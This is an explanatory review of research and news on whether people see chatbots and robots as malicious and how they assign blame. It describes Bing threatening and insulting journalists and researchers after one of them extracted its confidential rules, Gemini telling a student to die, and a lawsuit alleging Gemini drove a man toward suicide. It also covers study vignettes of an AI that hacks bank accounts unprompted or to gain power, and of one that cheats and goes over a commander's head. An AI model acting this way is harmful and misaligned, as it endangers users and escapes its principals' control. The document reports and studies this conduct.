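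The descriptions also changed how GPT-3 users rated the chatbot. The first three rows of the table group people by what they read, and the last three by what they concluded.

| Average rating by GPT-3 users, 1 to 7 | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Effective mental-health advice | Would recommend to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read: no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 | 3.89 |
| Read: manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
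| Read: caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 | 4.83 |
| Concluded: no motives | 4.37 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 3.76 |
| Concluded: manipulative | 2.38 | 2.94 | 2.13 | 2.38 |
| Concluded: caring | 5.17 | 5.42 | 4.73 | 4.95 |

The warning reduced trust but had little other effect. Compared with the neutral group, people who read it thought the advice was about as good and were about as willing to recommend the chatbot. The caring description raised all four ratings.

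The few people who concluded that the chatbot was manipulative rated it far lower than the others did. They also complained more often that it said things that made no sense, so it isn't clear whether a poor conversation made them suspicious or only seemed poor because they already were.

With ELIZA, the descriptions made no reliable difference to these ratings, because users found it repetitive and often nonsensical. They gave it about 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness and little more than 1 for the quality of its advice. Only about 15 of the 150 thought it cared.

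### The feedback loop

The researchers also used software to score how positive or negative each message was. Among GPT-3 users who concluded that the chatbot was manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this as a loop in which a suspicious user writes more coldly, the language model replies in the same tone, and the reply confirms the suspicion. They describe a matching loop for users who thought the chatbot cared.

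The negative loop has better support than the positive one. When people saw the chatbot as caring, its messages became slightly more positive by one of two scoring methods, but the trend fell just short of reliable by the other. The users' messages did not become more positive by either method.

Even the negative trend was weak, with the stage of the conversation accounting for only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in tone. The significance tests also appear to treat each message as a separate observation, although all the messages came from the same 16 people and their chatbot. The analysis grouped people by what they said at the end, so a conversation that turned negative for some other reason could have led them to see manipulation. ELIZA's conversations showed no such pattern. This fits the idea of a loop, because ELIZA's rules do not adapt to a user's mood as a language model can.

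### What people assume without a warning

Few people believed the warning. In The Tech's *Silicon Souls* (2023), Liu says that many of those who had read it answered "caring" or "no motive" instead. Pataranutaporn suggested to Axios that people are biased towards the positive and may want to judge an AI for themselves. Liu told MIT's news office that a negative description may make people form their own opinion rather than adopt the one they are given.

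These participants may have dropped their suspicion because of evidence rather than optimism. The researchers had invented the sales motive, and someone who watches for a sales pitch for half an hour without getting one has good reason to stop suspecting one.

Every participant read something about the chatbot's motives, so there was no group that had been told nothing. The two groups that got no warning come closest. If the figure of 24 per cent for the warned group is right, only about 4 per cent of the other participants saw manipulation. People who use a polite chatbot therefore rarely see malice in it, and a warning changes the minds of perhaps one in five.

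That result concerns a single session with a chatbot that did nothing hostile and ran on a model now several generations old. The study's abstract, on MIT Media Lab's project page, leaves long-term effects to further work.

### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. Within days, some posted screenshots of its insults and threats. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* describes a long conversation with a reporter from the Associated Press. The chatbot complained about earlier coverage of its mistakes and compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also mocked the reporter's face and teeth and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

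Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) describes two more targets. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to produce what looked like its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, he asked it what it knew about him. It listed his public details, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and wrote that it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him. It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can expose you, I can ruin you", and then deleted its messages. To Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it instead declared its love, and it urged him to leave his wife.

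According to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, Bing's apparent desires and opinions led some people to conclude that it had become sentient to some degree. Time reported that von Hagen, one of the chatbot's targets, did not feel at risk of revenge because its capabilities were limited. His reasoning leaves open whether Bing bore a grudge. He worried more about later systems with more power.

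O'Brien, the reporter in the Associated Press conversation, knew the chatbot could not think or feel. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), he says a person can "intellectualize the basics of how it works" and still find its messages deeply unsettling. Roose lost a night's sleep. A threat can evidently frighten a user who doesn't believe anyone means it, so a user's fear is poor evidence that they see the chatbot as malicious.

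Specialists disagreed about how to describe the chatbot. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "autocomplete on steroids" and thought it had no idea what it was saying. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that words such as "malevolent" make little sense for something so alien. He did not find this comforting, because he thought nobody knew what such systems wanted or what they would do. Marcus's view resembles that of the observer who called the painkiller chatbot broken. Leahy's view doesn't match that of any of the three observers, since he thought a system could be dangerous without being broken or cruel.

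Microsoft attributed the problem to long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, the company wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Roose had admitted trying to push the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that teasing a model down "a hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality, as quoted in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023). Microsoft later capped conversations at six turns, according to its update on the preview.

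Pataranutaporn and colleagues also proposed reflected tone later that year to explain why some of their conversations soured. It explains Roose's experience well, but the others less well. O'Brien found that Bing became defensive after only a few questions about its mistakes. Von Hagen had only asked what it knew about him. Bing could search the web, where his post was public, and a model trained on many human quarrels may have continued the conversation as an insulted person would.

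Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that Microsoft was treating defamation and emotional distress as a matter of tone. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi replied to such criticism that the incidents were "literally a handful" among up to a million previews. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to treat these episodes as typical of how people see chatbots. They became public because they were startling, and several of the targets were journalists or researchers who had set out to test the system.

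### The Gemini reply in November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it sent him a message that began "This is for you, human. You and only you." The message called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended by asking him to die.

CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes Reddy and his sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him. He said the message "seemed very direct" and had scared him for more than a day. She said she had never seen anything "quite this malicious and seemingly directed to the reader". In the same statement, she said that something had "slipped through the cracks", which is how people talk about a faulty safety check. She may have been calling the text malicious without believing that Gemini wished her brother dead.

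Google called the reply an example of the "non-sensical responses" language models sometimes give, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. The siblings thought this played down a message that could have pushed a vulnerable person towards suicide. "Non-sensical" is also an odd description of wording that was fluent and to the point, though the reply made no sense in a conversation about helping old people. Google did not explain where the words came from, and Microsoft's account of long sessions and provocation would not fit either if Reddy did nothing to prompt the reply, as he says.

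Some people on Reddit and other forums suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into writing the nasty message. Like the players in Morewedge's ultimatum games, they looked for a person behind it.

Reddy wanted the company to be held responsible for the message. He compared the reply to a threat from one person to another, which might have legal consequences. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, he also compared Gemini to an electrical device that starts a fire, for which the manufacturer is responsible. He drew the same conclusion from both comparisons, although the first treats the chatbot as something like a person and the second treats it as a product. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports a later and much graver case that also targets the company, a lawsuit against Google by the father of a 36-year-old man.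 The father alleges that Gemini convinced his son to kill himself and to stage a "mass casualty event" near Miami's airport.

### Seven kinds of misconduct

News reports feature the people with the strongest reactions. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts, including some who did not use chatbots. The interviews began with open questions about language models, and only about a third of the participants mentioned any bad behaviour in answer to the first few. When asked directly how these systems could be bad, all but two gave an example.

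Banks then showed them seven invented conversations that looked like screenshots of ChatGPT. Each illustrated a different kind of moral violation.

| What the AI does | Participants who called it bad, out of 28 | Most frequent complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a user who had a rough day that they may be a flop | 16 | It injures the user |
| Wins three coin tosses in a row against a user and denies cheating | 20 | Trickery |
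| Goes over a commander's head with military advice | 20 | It acts without permission |
| Reveals that it uses a user's chats to improve itself and its profits | 6 | Lack of consent |
| Insists that a student write an illogical paper | 25 | Belligerence |
| Locks a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours | 21 | Domination |
| Invents attractions for a holiday in Hawaii | 15 | Untrue statements, without intent |

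Participants made two complaints about nearly all of the conversations, whatever violation Banks had meant to illustrate: the AI had failed to do its job, and it had been rude, pushy or otherwise socially out of place. Some made the first complaint even about the demoralising message, objecting that the user had asked for a confidence boost and had not got one. Banks suggests that people expect an AI to be a useful, agreeable and generally obedient tool, and that it behaves badly when it falls short of that, which it can do without any wish to hurt.

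Many participants blamed people. In answer to the general questions, 17 pointed to how people use the technology, and one called such trouble "a people problem". When they saw the conversations, some thought the user was foolish to argue with a machine instead of closing the window, and those with more experience of chatbots often criticised the user's prompts. Others blamed the programmer. One participant thought the AI was looking out for its own interests, but didn't blame the AI for this, saying it must come from whoever had programmed it.

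Participants blamed users and programmers least for the chatbot that insisted on an illogical paper. Some thought it was broken or hacked. They described the military system most in terms of independent action and intention, but the intention was not always bad. One participant thought it had been trying to keep the team safe.

The numbers in this study are only a guide, because Banks analyzed the answers alone, the sample was small and leaned liberal, and some answers fitted several categories. The participants were also judging what had happened to a fictional user, whereas Reddy was reading a message addressed to him.

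### A conversational style lowers suspicion

Bing and Gemini were alarming partly because they wrote like people. In ordinary use, the same quality makes users less wary. Liao and Sundar tested this in 2026 with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a prepared set and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of the falsehoods were blatant, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

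People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, explains that a chatty reply made people rely less on what the researchers call the negative machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgements.

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* also tested possible remedies. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before going on, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would make the button look more effective than it was.

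This experiment measured whether people believed the chatbot, not whether they thought it meant well. Someone can doubt an answer about ginger without suspecting a bad motive. But a user who doesn't notice that an answer is false has no reason to ask whether the chatbot is broken, careless or cruel. In the painkiller example, a friendly manner would tend to delay that question until the kidneys got worse.

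### When users do see malice

In the Gemini case, both siblings were struck that the message was addressed to its reader. Sumedha Reddy was not that reader, so a person can see a message as malicious without being its target, as long as it clearly has one. False medical advice, by contrast, would be worded the same no matter who asked for it. However, none of these studies varied whether a hostile message was personal, and Gemini's message was also far more extreme than anything in Banks's interviews.

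People also seem more likely to see malice when the AI has an apparent motive. Thirteen of Banks's participants described the coin-toss game in terms of trickery, manipulation or cheating, and the AI stood to gain from that game because a losing user had to donate to a charity for AI welfare. Only five described the invented holiday attractions, from which the AI gained nothing, as lying or misleading. This matches the findings on robots that cheated to win or to lose, although the fictional user in the coin-toss game also accused the AI of cheating, which may have suggested the idea to participants. Bing's threats also had an apparent motive, since von Hagen had exposed its rules and the Associated Press had reported its errors, and a person might resent either.

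But people don't need to see a motive to think a chatbot is malicious, and seeing one isn't always enough. Gemini had no apparent motive when it became hostile to a student who was doing homework. When an AI admitted to using someone's chats for profit, nobody in Banks's interviews called this disloyal, and several thought the user should have known.

Researchers have tested only one of these conditions, a prior warning, by random assignment. The warning raised the share of people who saw manipulation from roughly 4 to 24 per cent, although the chatbot did nothing to justify it. News coverage could have a similar effect, particularly if it describes AI in human terms. Ed Finn, one of Pataranutaporn's co-authors, says in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that mistrust in a conversation leads to deeper mistrust. If a chatbot copies its user's tone, as Microsoft said Bing did, a wary user who writes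 sharply may get a sharp reply, which gives better grounds for suspicion than the warning alone.

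## A farming robot that risks poisoning people: do people think it knew?

People who received a threat from Bing or Gemini had to guess what, if anything, the chatbot knew or wanted. Two philosophers, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, instead told people that a robot knew about a danger, then asked whether it really knew, whether it wanted the damage and how much blame it deserved.

### Why the state of mind matters

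For most serious offences, a prosecutor must show a guilty mind, or mens rea, as well as harm, because the same death can result from bad luck or from a plan. People make a similar distinction in everyday moral judgments, and the Path Model of Blame includes it as the question of whether an act was intentional.

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes several guilty states of mind. Someone who acts purposely aims to cause the harm, while someone who acts recklessly knows that an action carries a substantial risk of harm and does it anyway, perhaps hoping that nothing will happen. Recklessness is worse than an honest mistake, but it falls short of malice because it doesn't require wanting anyone to get hurt.

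### Jarvis and the fertiliser

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a short story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or an AI robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and the story states either that Jarvis knows this or that Jarvis does not. In half the versions, the season is dry, the pollution is severe and many people fall seriously ill. In the other half, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls seriously ill.

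Each participant read one of the twelve versions and answered four questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in the answers each feature of the story explained, setting aside variation explained by the other features.

| Question | Human, company or robot | Jarvis knew or did not | People fell ill or did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Jarvis know he would pollute the groundwater? | 0.9% | 57.4% | 0.2% |
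| Did Jarvis want to pollute it? | 0.6% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| How wrong was the action? | 0.1% | 18.9% | 1.8% |
| How much blame does Jarvis deserve? | 3.8% | 21.9% | 0.2% |

Participants' judgments depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a robot or an employee. When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants agreed, almost as much for the robot as for the employee. They also thought that a robot that knowingly polluted the water had acted wrongly and deserved blame.

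Participants did not think Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater. Knowledge made a desire to pollute seem more likely, but the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version, for the human and the company as well as the robot. Overall, participants saw Jarvis as reckless rather than malicious. Even a high rating would not have shown that they saw malice, because the question was about polluting groundwater, not making people ill.

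When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not Jarvis had known about the pollution. The paper's abstract calls blame "relatively similar" for the three kinds of agent, which is fair as a summary of the averages but obscures this reliable difference. Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain saved everyone, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. For humans and companies, a bad outcome tends to increase blame, and it did so here when Jarvis had not known.

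*Guilty Artificial Minds* favors the explanation that when there are real victims, people want someone who can answer for the damage. A robot can't pay compensation, so people play down its guilt and keep looking for a human. An earlier draft of the paper offers another possibility, that people assign blame partly to deter others, and unplugging one robot would not deter other robots.

The effect may not need much explaining, because the evidence for it is weak. The drop in blame for the robot was barely reliable when the robot had known about the pollution, and not reliable when it hadn't. In a second experiment with a similar story, the outcome made no reliable difference to how much people blamed the robot.

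These results count against dyadic completion, the idea that suffering makes people look for an agent who intended it. Participants were no more inclined to think that Jarvis had wanted the pollution in the dry-season versions, where many people fell ill. However, they had less opportunity to infer intent than they would after a real accident, because they had already read what Jarvis knew.

### "Knew" in quotation marks

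A person who says that a robot knew something may mean only that the information was in its memory. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people start by treating a robot as if it had goals (the intentional stance) and slip from there into attributing a mind to it. If so, drawing people's attention to the wording should make them choose a weaker claim, unless they meant what they said.

To find out, the researchers showed participants the story again and asked how much they agreed with each of four statements, all on one screen: that Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the wording about information, and more so for the robot than for the employee.

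The four wordings produced only small differences, which were much the same for the human, the company and the robot. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute knowledge to robots literally, not just metaphorically.

The test has two weaknesses. First, participants did not have to choose between the statements, and someone who thinks Jarvis knew can consistently agree that Jarvis had information. Second, participants may have ignored the quotation marks. Writing that a man "knew" something normally implies that he didn't really know it, so participants should have objected to this wording for the employee, who plainly did know, but they accepted it. Across all participants, ratings of the plain and the quoted word had a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that most people read them as the same statement. If participants ignored the quotation marks for the human, the similar ratings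 for the robot are little evidence that they thought it really knew.

Participants were also judging a character in a story. The earlier draft discusses a proposal by the philosopher Susanne Schmetkamp that people understand artificial agents much as they understand fictional characters, who have no real beliefs but can represent them. Readers can say that Hamlet knew who killed his father without believing that Hamlet exists. Participants could likewise accept that Jarvis knew, as a fact stated in the story, without thinking that any actual machine knows anything. The robot in the story also had a human name and the pronoun "he". The draft includes the caveat that participants may have pictured a futuristic, human-like machine.

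Much research on robots nevertheless treats such answers as beliefs. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) questions this, noting that a person's mental model of a robot may not consist of beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### What the robot is able to understand

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, the same two researchers (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) asked how much a robot must be able to understand before people blame it. They framed the question with a contrast between a toaster, which nobody would call reckless for starting a fire, and an adolescent who plays with matches, whom we might. They gave 347 Americans a new version of the Jarvis story in which Jarvis was always a robot. It was aware of a 20 per cent chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and it used the fertiliser anyway.

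The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health. A more advanced Jarvis also had concepts of pollution and human health, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions. For example, it had learned about distress by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

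Participants saw the simplest robot as much less reckless than the other two, and blamed it much less. The robot's abilities explained 35 per cent of the variation in perceived recklessness and 13 per cent of the variation in blame. Adding quasi-emotions made no reliable difference to either. Participants thought the action about equally wrong whichever robot did it, so they judged the simplest robot's action wrong without blaming the robot very much.

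Kneer and Stuart measured recklessness by asking whether Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk. A robot without a concept of health can hardly know that, so part of the result follows from the story itself. They conclude that understanding other minds is the decisive ability, but the middle robot also differed from the simplest one in vocabulary and conversation, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.

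Participants thought the farming company that owned Jarvis was more reckless, and its choice more wrong, when it had put the simplest robot in charge. They also blamed the company more in that case, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart still conclude that people shift blame from the owner to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated.

A simpler explanation is that a company is careless if it lets a machine with no concept of human health choose its fertiliser, and less careless if the machine understands what pollution does. The company could therefore deserve less blame for using a better robot even if nobody blamed the robot. The two blame questions were also about different acts: Jarvis using the fertiliser, and the company having Jarvis manage the fields.

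### A factory robot that means to do it

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, included a robot that wishes to hurt someone, which none of the Jarvis stories did. In the first of their three experiments, with 276 Americans, a factory robot called George kills Lucy, who maintains the machines, by crushing her head. In one version, George has learned that it works faster without Lucy's interference and hits her intentionally. In another, it malfunctions and fails to recognise her. In a third, readers are told only that George was not meant to be in the area that day.

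The other two experiments, with 186 and 151 people, kept the intentional and accidental versions but reduced the harm. In one, George cuts Lucy's finger. In the other, it stops taking her commands, and the company loses orders and profit. Participants rated how much blame, condemnation and punishment the robot, the company and the developers each deserved, and the researchers averaged the three ratings for each.

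| Average blame, 1 to 7 | Robot | Company | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, intentional | 4.35 | 5.33 | 6.13 |
| Death, intent not stated | 3.49 | 5.57 | 5.84 |
| Death, malfunction | 2.93 | 5.52 | 5.94 |
| Cut finger, intentional | 4.30 | 4.80 | 5.39 |
| Cut finger, malfunction | 2.00 | 4.32 | 4.86 |
| Lost profit, intentional | 3.57 | 4.57 | 5.46 |
| Lost profit, malfunction | 2.37 | 3.98 | 4.56 |

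Intent increased blame for the robot in all three experiments, and the increase was largest when the injury was minor. Even then, participants blamed the robot less than the company, and the company less than the developers.

Blaming the robot more did not mean blaming the humans less. When Lucy died, the robot's intent made little difference to how much participants blamed the company and the developers. In the two milder stories, participants blamed both more when the robot had acted intentionally. In the first experiment, blame for the robot was unrelated to blame for the humans, and in the third, people who blamed the robot more also tended to blame the company and the developers more. This fits poorly with the idea that blame moves from owner to machine, although participants rated each party separately and did not have to divide up a fixed amount of blame.

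The third version of the death best shows whether people see malice, because it doesn't say whether George acted intentionally. Asked whether it had, participants gave an average of 2.98 out of 7, closer to the malfunction version (2.10) than to the version that stated intent (6.09). Even though the death was gruesome, most of them did not conclude that the robot had meant it. The experiments therefore show that intent increases blame once people accept it, but not that people readily infer it themselves.

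Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also measured how much mind people saw in George. When Lucy died, people rated George lower on agency if it had malfunctioned (4.76) than if it had killed her on purpose (5.53) or its intent was not stated (5.49). Swiderska and Küster had found that people saw less agency in a care robot that kicked an old man, but their agency scale included knowing right from wrong. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's scale covered only remembering, recognising, reasoning and communicating. That may be why the results differ, although Sullivan and Fosso Wamba had no version in which George did no harm.

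People thought George had more capacity for experience, such as anger or pleasure, when it hurt Lucy on purpose. Those who saw more experience in George also blamed it more, while differences in perceived agency did not explain the extra blame. Typecasting predicts instead that people will blame a machine less if it seems able to feel. The intentional version of the death story may have exaggerated the result, because it said it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which invites readers to think about its feelings. But the cut-finger story had no such sentence and produced the same pattern, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that wanting Lucy out of the way is itself a kind of feeling, so people who accept that George wanted this already believe it has some capacity for experience.

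### A driving aid that is only a tool

George and Jarvis both acted on their own, but the AI assistant in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) only warns the driver, either by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The team, at LMU Munich, had 746 people read about a driver with this assistant. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible.

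After a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points higher than an inactive one, and they rated the driver 28 points lower when the assistant was active. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated an active assistant 137 points higher than an inactive one and gave it and the driver about equal credit. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants nevertheless agreed in every version that the assistant was a tool.

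When the assistant was active, people no longer firmly denied that it was responsible for a crash, but they didn't go as far as holding it responsible. With the assistant inactive, the driver scored 143 points more than the assistant did. No driver can score above 100, so the inactive assistant's average was at most about −43. Adding 47 points brings the active assistant to roughly neutral at best. People were much readier to give it credit.

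Longin and colleagues link this to the inverse outcome effect, because in both cases people hold an AI less responsible when the outcome is bad. But a warning that prevents a crash helps bring about the good outcome, whereas Jarvis's good outcome came only from luck with the rain.

The researchers then repeated the crash story with 194 other people, without calling the device AI. People again saw it as a tool, but this time its rating did not reliably depend on whether it was active. The word "AI" seems to have been enough to make people consider whether the machine might be responsible, though they still saw it only as a tool.

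### Do people answer only because someone asks?

A participant who has never wondered whether a robot can know anything must still pick a number on a questionnaire. That number may reflect politeness or the wording of the story rather than an opinion they already held.

The Munich control study answers the crudest version of this objection, because people who were asked the same question about a device without AI did not assign responsibility to it. Participants in the other studies also said no when they had reason to, denying that Jarvis wanted the pollution and that the simplest version of Jarvis knew of the health risk. Stuart and Kneer also mention a case in which people accepted that an AI system's pictures could be art but did not credit the system with artistic intentions.

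But a careful reader could give most of these answers without having any view about machines. If a story states that Jarvis knows about the pollution, participants who agree that Jarvis knew may only be showing that they understood the story. Explanations in people's own words are better evidence. De Graaf and Malle asked people to explain what a robot had done. Stuart and Kneer report that people referred to the robot's beliefs and desires much as they did for humans, although they mentioned wants and needs less often for the robot. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI system that had hacked bank accounts, and a fifth of them mentioned the system's autonomy when explaining their judgements.

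People are less willing to say that a robot has a mind when asked directly. In an earlier study by Banks, about 60 per cent of people said that a particular robot did not have one. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, some 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent, but a sizeable minority were not. Averages on a seven-point scale can hide this split, because a group in which some people blame the robot fully and others not at all may have the same average as a group in which everyone blames it moderately.

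So people naturally use the language of knowledge for machines, and not just to oblige a researcher. Their ratings of blame are harder to take at face value, because blaming a machine has so few consequences. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) points out that accusing a person risks wronging someone innocent, while an AI doesn't suffer from punishment and criticism as a person would, which makes it a convenient target. In the fertiliser and factory studies, participants could blame the robot as much as they liked without taking anything away from the victims or the company. Asking them who should pay would test their judgement more severely.

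## An AI that hacks bank accounts: blame between system, user and developer

The robots in the fertiliser and factory stories worked for a company, but an AI assistant acts on requests from its users, so when it does harm, people can blame the user as well as the system and the company that built it. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied such a case in five experiments, published in 2026 as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the basic scenario, a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

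In the first experiment, 50 people rated the AI and Henry separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen them. On average, they blamed the AI more than Henry (78.4 against 45). They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and had been better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

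The AI's high rating is no surprise, since only the AI broke the law. Henry's rating is harder to explain, because he asked for nothing illegal. Some participants may have thought it careless to ask a powerful system for quick money without setting limits.

### How much the AI decides for itself

In the second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story. In one, Henry orders the AI to get the money by breaking into bank accounts. Another repeats the basic scenario. In the third, Henry tells the AI only that he wants to raise funds for a political campaign, and the AI, which has come to value influence, hacks the bank to gain money and power for itself. Carro and Lagnado call this variation "AI agency", but they changed the system's autonomy, meaning how far it chose its own goal and means.

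| Average blame, 0 to 100 | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI hacks to gain power for itself | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI hacks the same bank every time, so the 26-point rise in its blame suggests that people blame it more when the crime is its own idea. The 37-point fall in Henry's blame is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because his conduct changed too. The story calls him a malicious user when he orders the crime, but he makes an innocent request when he doesn't.

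People did not blame the AI more when it had a sinister goal of its own. The groups were large enough that a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The Path Model of Blame predicts more blame for selfish reasons, so it would lead us to expect a difference here, because an AI that robs a bank to carry out a user's request has a better reason than one that does it for power.

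Once people know that the AI decided to rob a bank, its motives may not matter much to them. The factory experiments found that intent increased blame for a robot, but they compared a deliberate act with a malfunction, not two deliberate acts with different motives.

The wording may also have hidden an effect of the AI's motive. In the basic scenario, the AI "took the initiative", weighed its options and chose "autonomously". The power-seeking version instead describes an emergent pattern of behaviour that Henry's remarks set off, which sounds more like a fault. The AI's motive may therefore have seemed worse but its choice less deliberate, so that the two effects cancelled out. Even the power-seeking AI was selfish rather than malicious. It wanted influence, and nothing in the story suggests that it wanted the bank's customers to suffer, so the scenario doesn't show that people would ignore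 a wish to hurt.

Henry's rating also stayed the same, although in the power-seeking version he only talked about his plans and asked for nothing. His ratings varied widely (standard deviation 35 points), so an average near 50 doesn't mean most people thought he deserved moderate blame.

### "Autonomous robot" or "machine"

Carro and Lagnado's stories stated what the AI had decided. Dawtry and Callan (2024) found in *Hazardous machinery* that calling a device an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine" can slightly increase its blame even when the story doesn't describe any decisions. Their first two experiments, with 145 and 143 people, used accidents in 24 settings, such as a car plant where a metal rod on the production line impales a worker in the shoulder. Each participant read eight stories, four about an "autonomous robot" and four about a "machine", and the stories for each setting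 differed only in that label.

People blamed the "autonomous robot" more than the "machine", by 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in one experiment and 0.35 points in the other. They also rated it about 0.3 points higher on agency, which accounted for roughly half of the extra blame. Perceived experience could not explain any of it, because people attributed almost no experience to either device. In the factory stories, by contrast, people who thought the robot could feel blamed it more, perhaps because that robot was described as wanting something.

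In the third experiment, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot on a military raid. The robot fires its machine gun, in circumstances the story leaves unclear, and a girl dies. Half the participants read that the robot had advanced sensors, recognised people and objects well and needed little human oversight, and the other half read about a simpler model. Participants blamed the advanced robot more (3.53 against 2.95), though both averages were below the middle of the scale. This is better evidence that perceived agency increases blame than the correlations in the earlier experiments, because Dawtry and Callan varied the robot's abilities themselves, but it doesn't show which of those abilities mattered.

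Changing the machine did not reduce the blame on the humans in these stories. People blamed a safety manager just as much when the device was a "machine" as when it was an "autonomous robot". They also blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator about as much whichever robot had fired, and always more than they blamed the robot. The blame on Henry had changed a great deal between versions of the bank story, but his actions had changed too, whereas the manager and the officer had the same duties in every version.

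People blame a human less when a machine takes over the human's part. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) compared drivers with users of autonomous cars, and compared soldiers who left the fighting to robots with those who fought in person. Participants put more blame on the drivers and on the soldiers who fought in person. When humans were less involved in the harm, participants directed blame towards other parties.

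### The same crime with the roles reversed

In Carro and Lagnado's third experiment, 160 people judged a scenario in which the AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank. Comparing their ratings with those from the second experiment shows how people judged a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

| Average blame, 0 to 100 | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 86.7 | 57.3 |
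| Carries out the order | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chooses to hack after a request for money | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in every role, with the largest gap for carrying out an order. People also judged the human to be more of a cause. In an earlier experiment by another team that included Lagnado, with humans in both roles, people saw the one who carried out the harmful act as more of a cause than the one who ordered it. When a human gave the order and an AI carried it out, people instead saw the human as more of a cause.

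Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy and control. A person can refuse to rob a bank, so one who follows an order to do so probably shares its aim. People may assume that an AI can't refuse and that whoever gives it instructions controls it. On this view, the human is more of a cause because the human could more easily have done otherwise.

However, Carro and Lagnado did not measure perceived control. They also compared two separately recruited samples, with average ages of about 38 and 45, rather than randomly assigned groups. And in the story where the AI gives the orders, it wants money to launch its own political campaign, which some readers may have found hard to take seriously.

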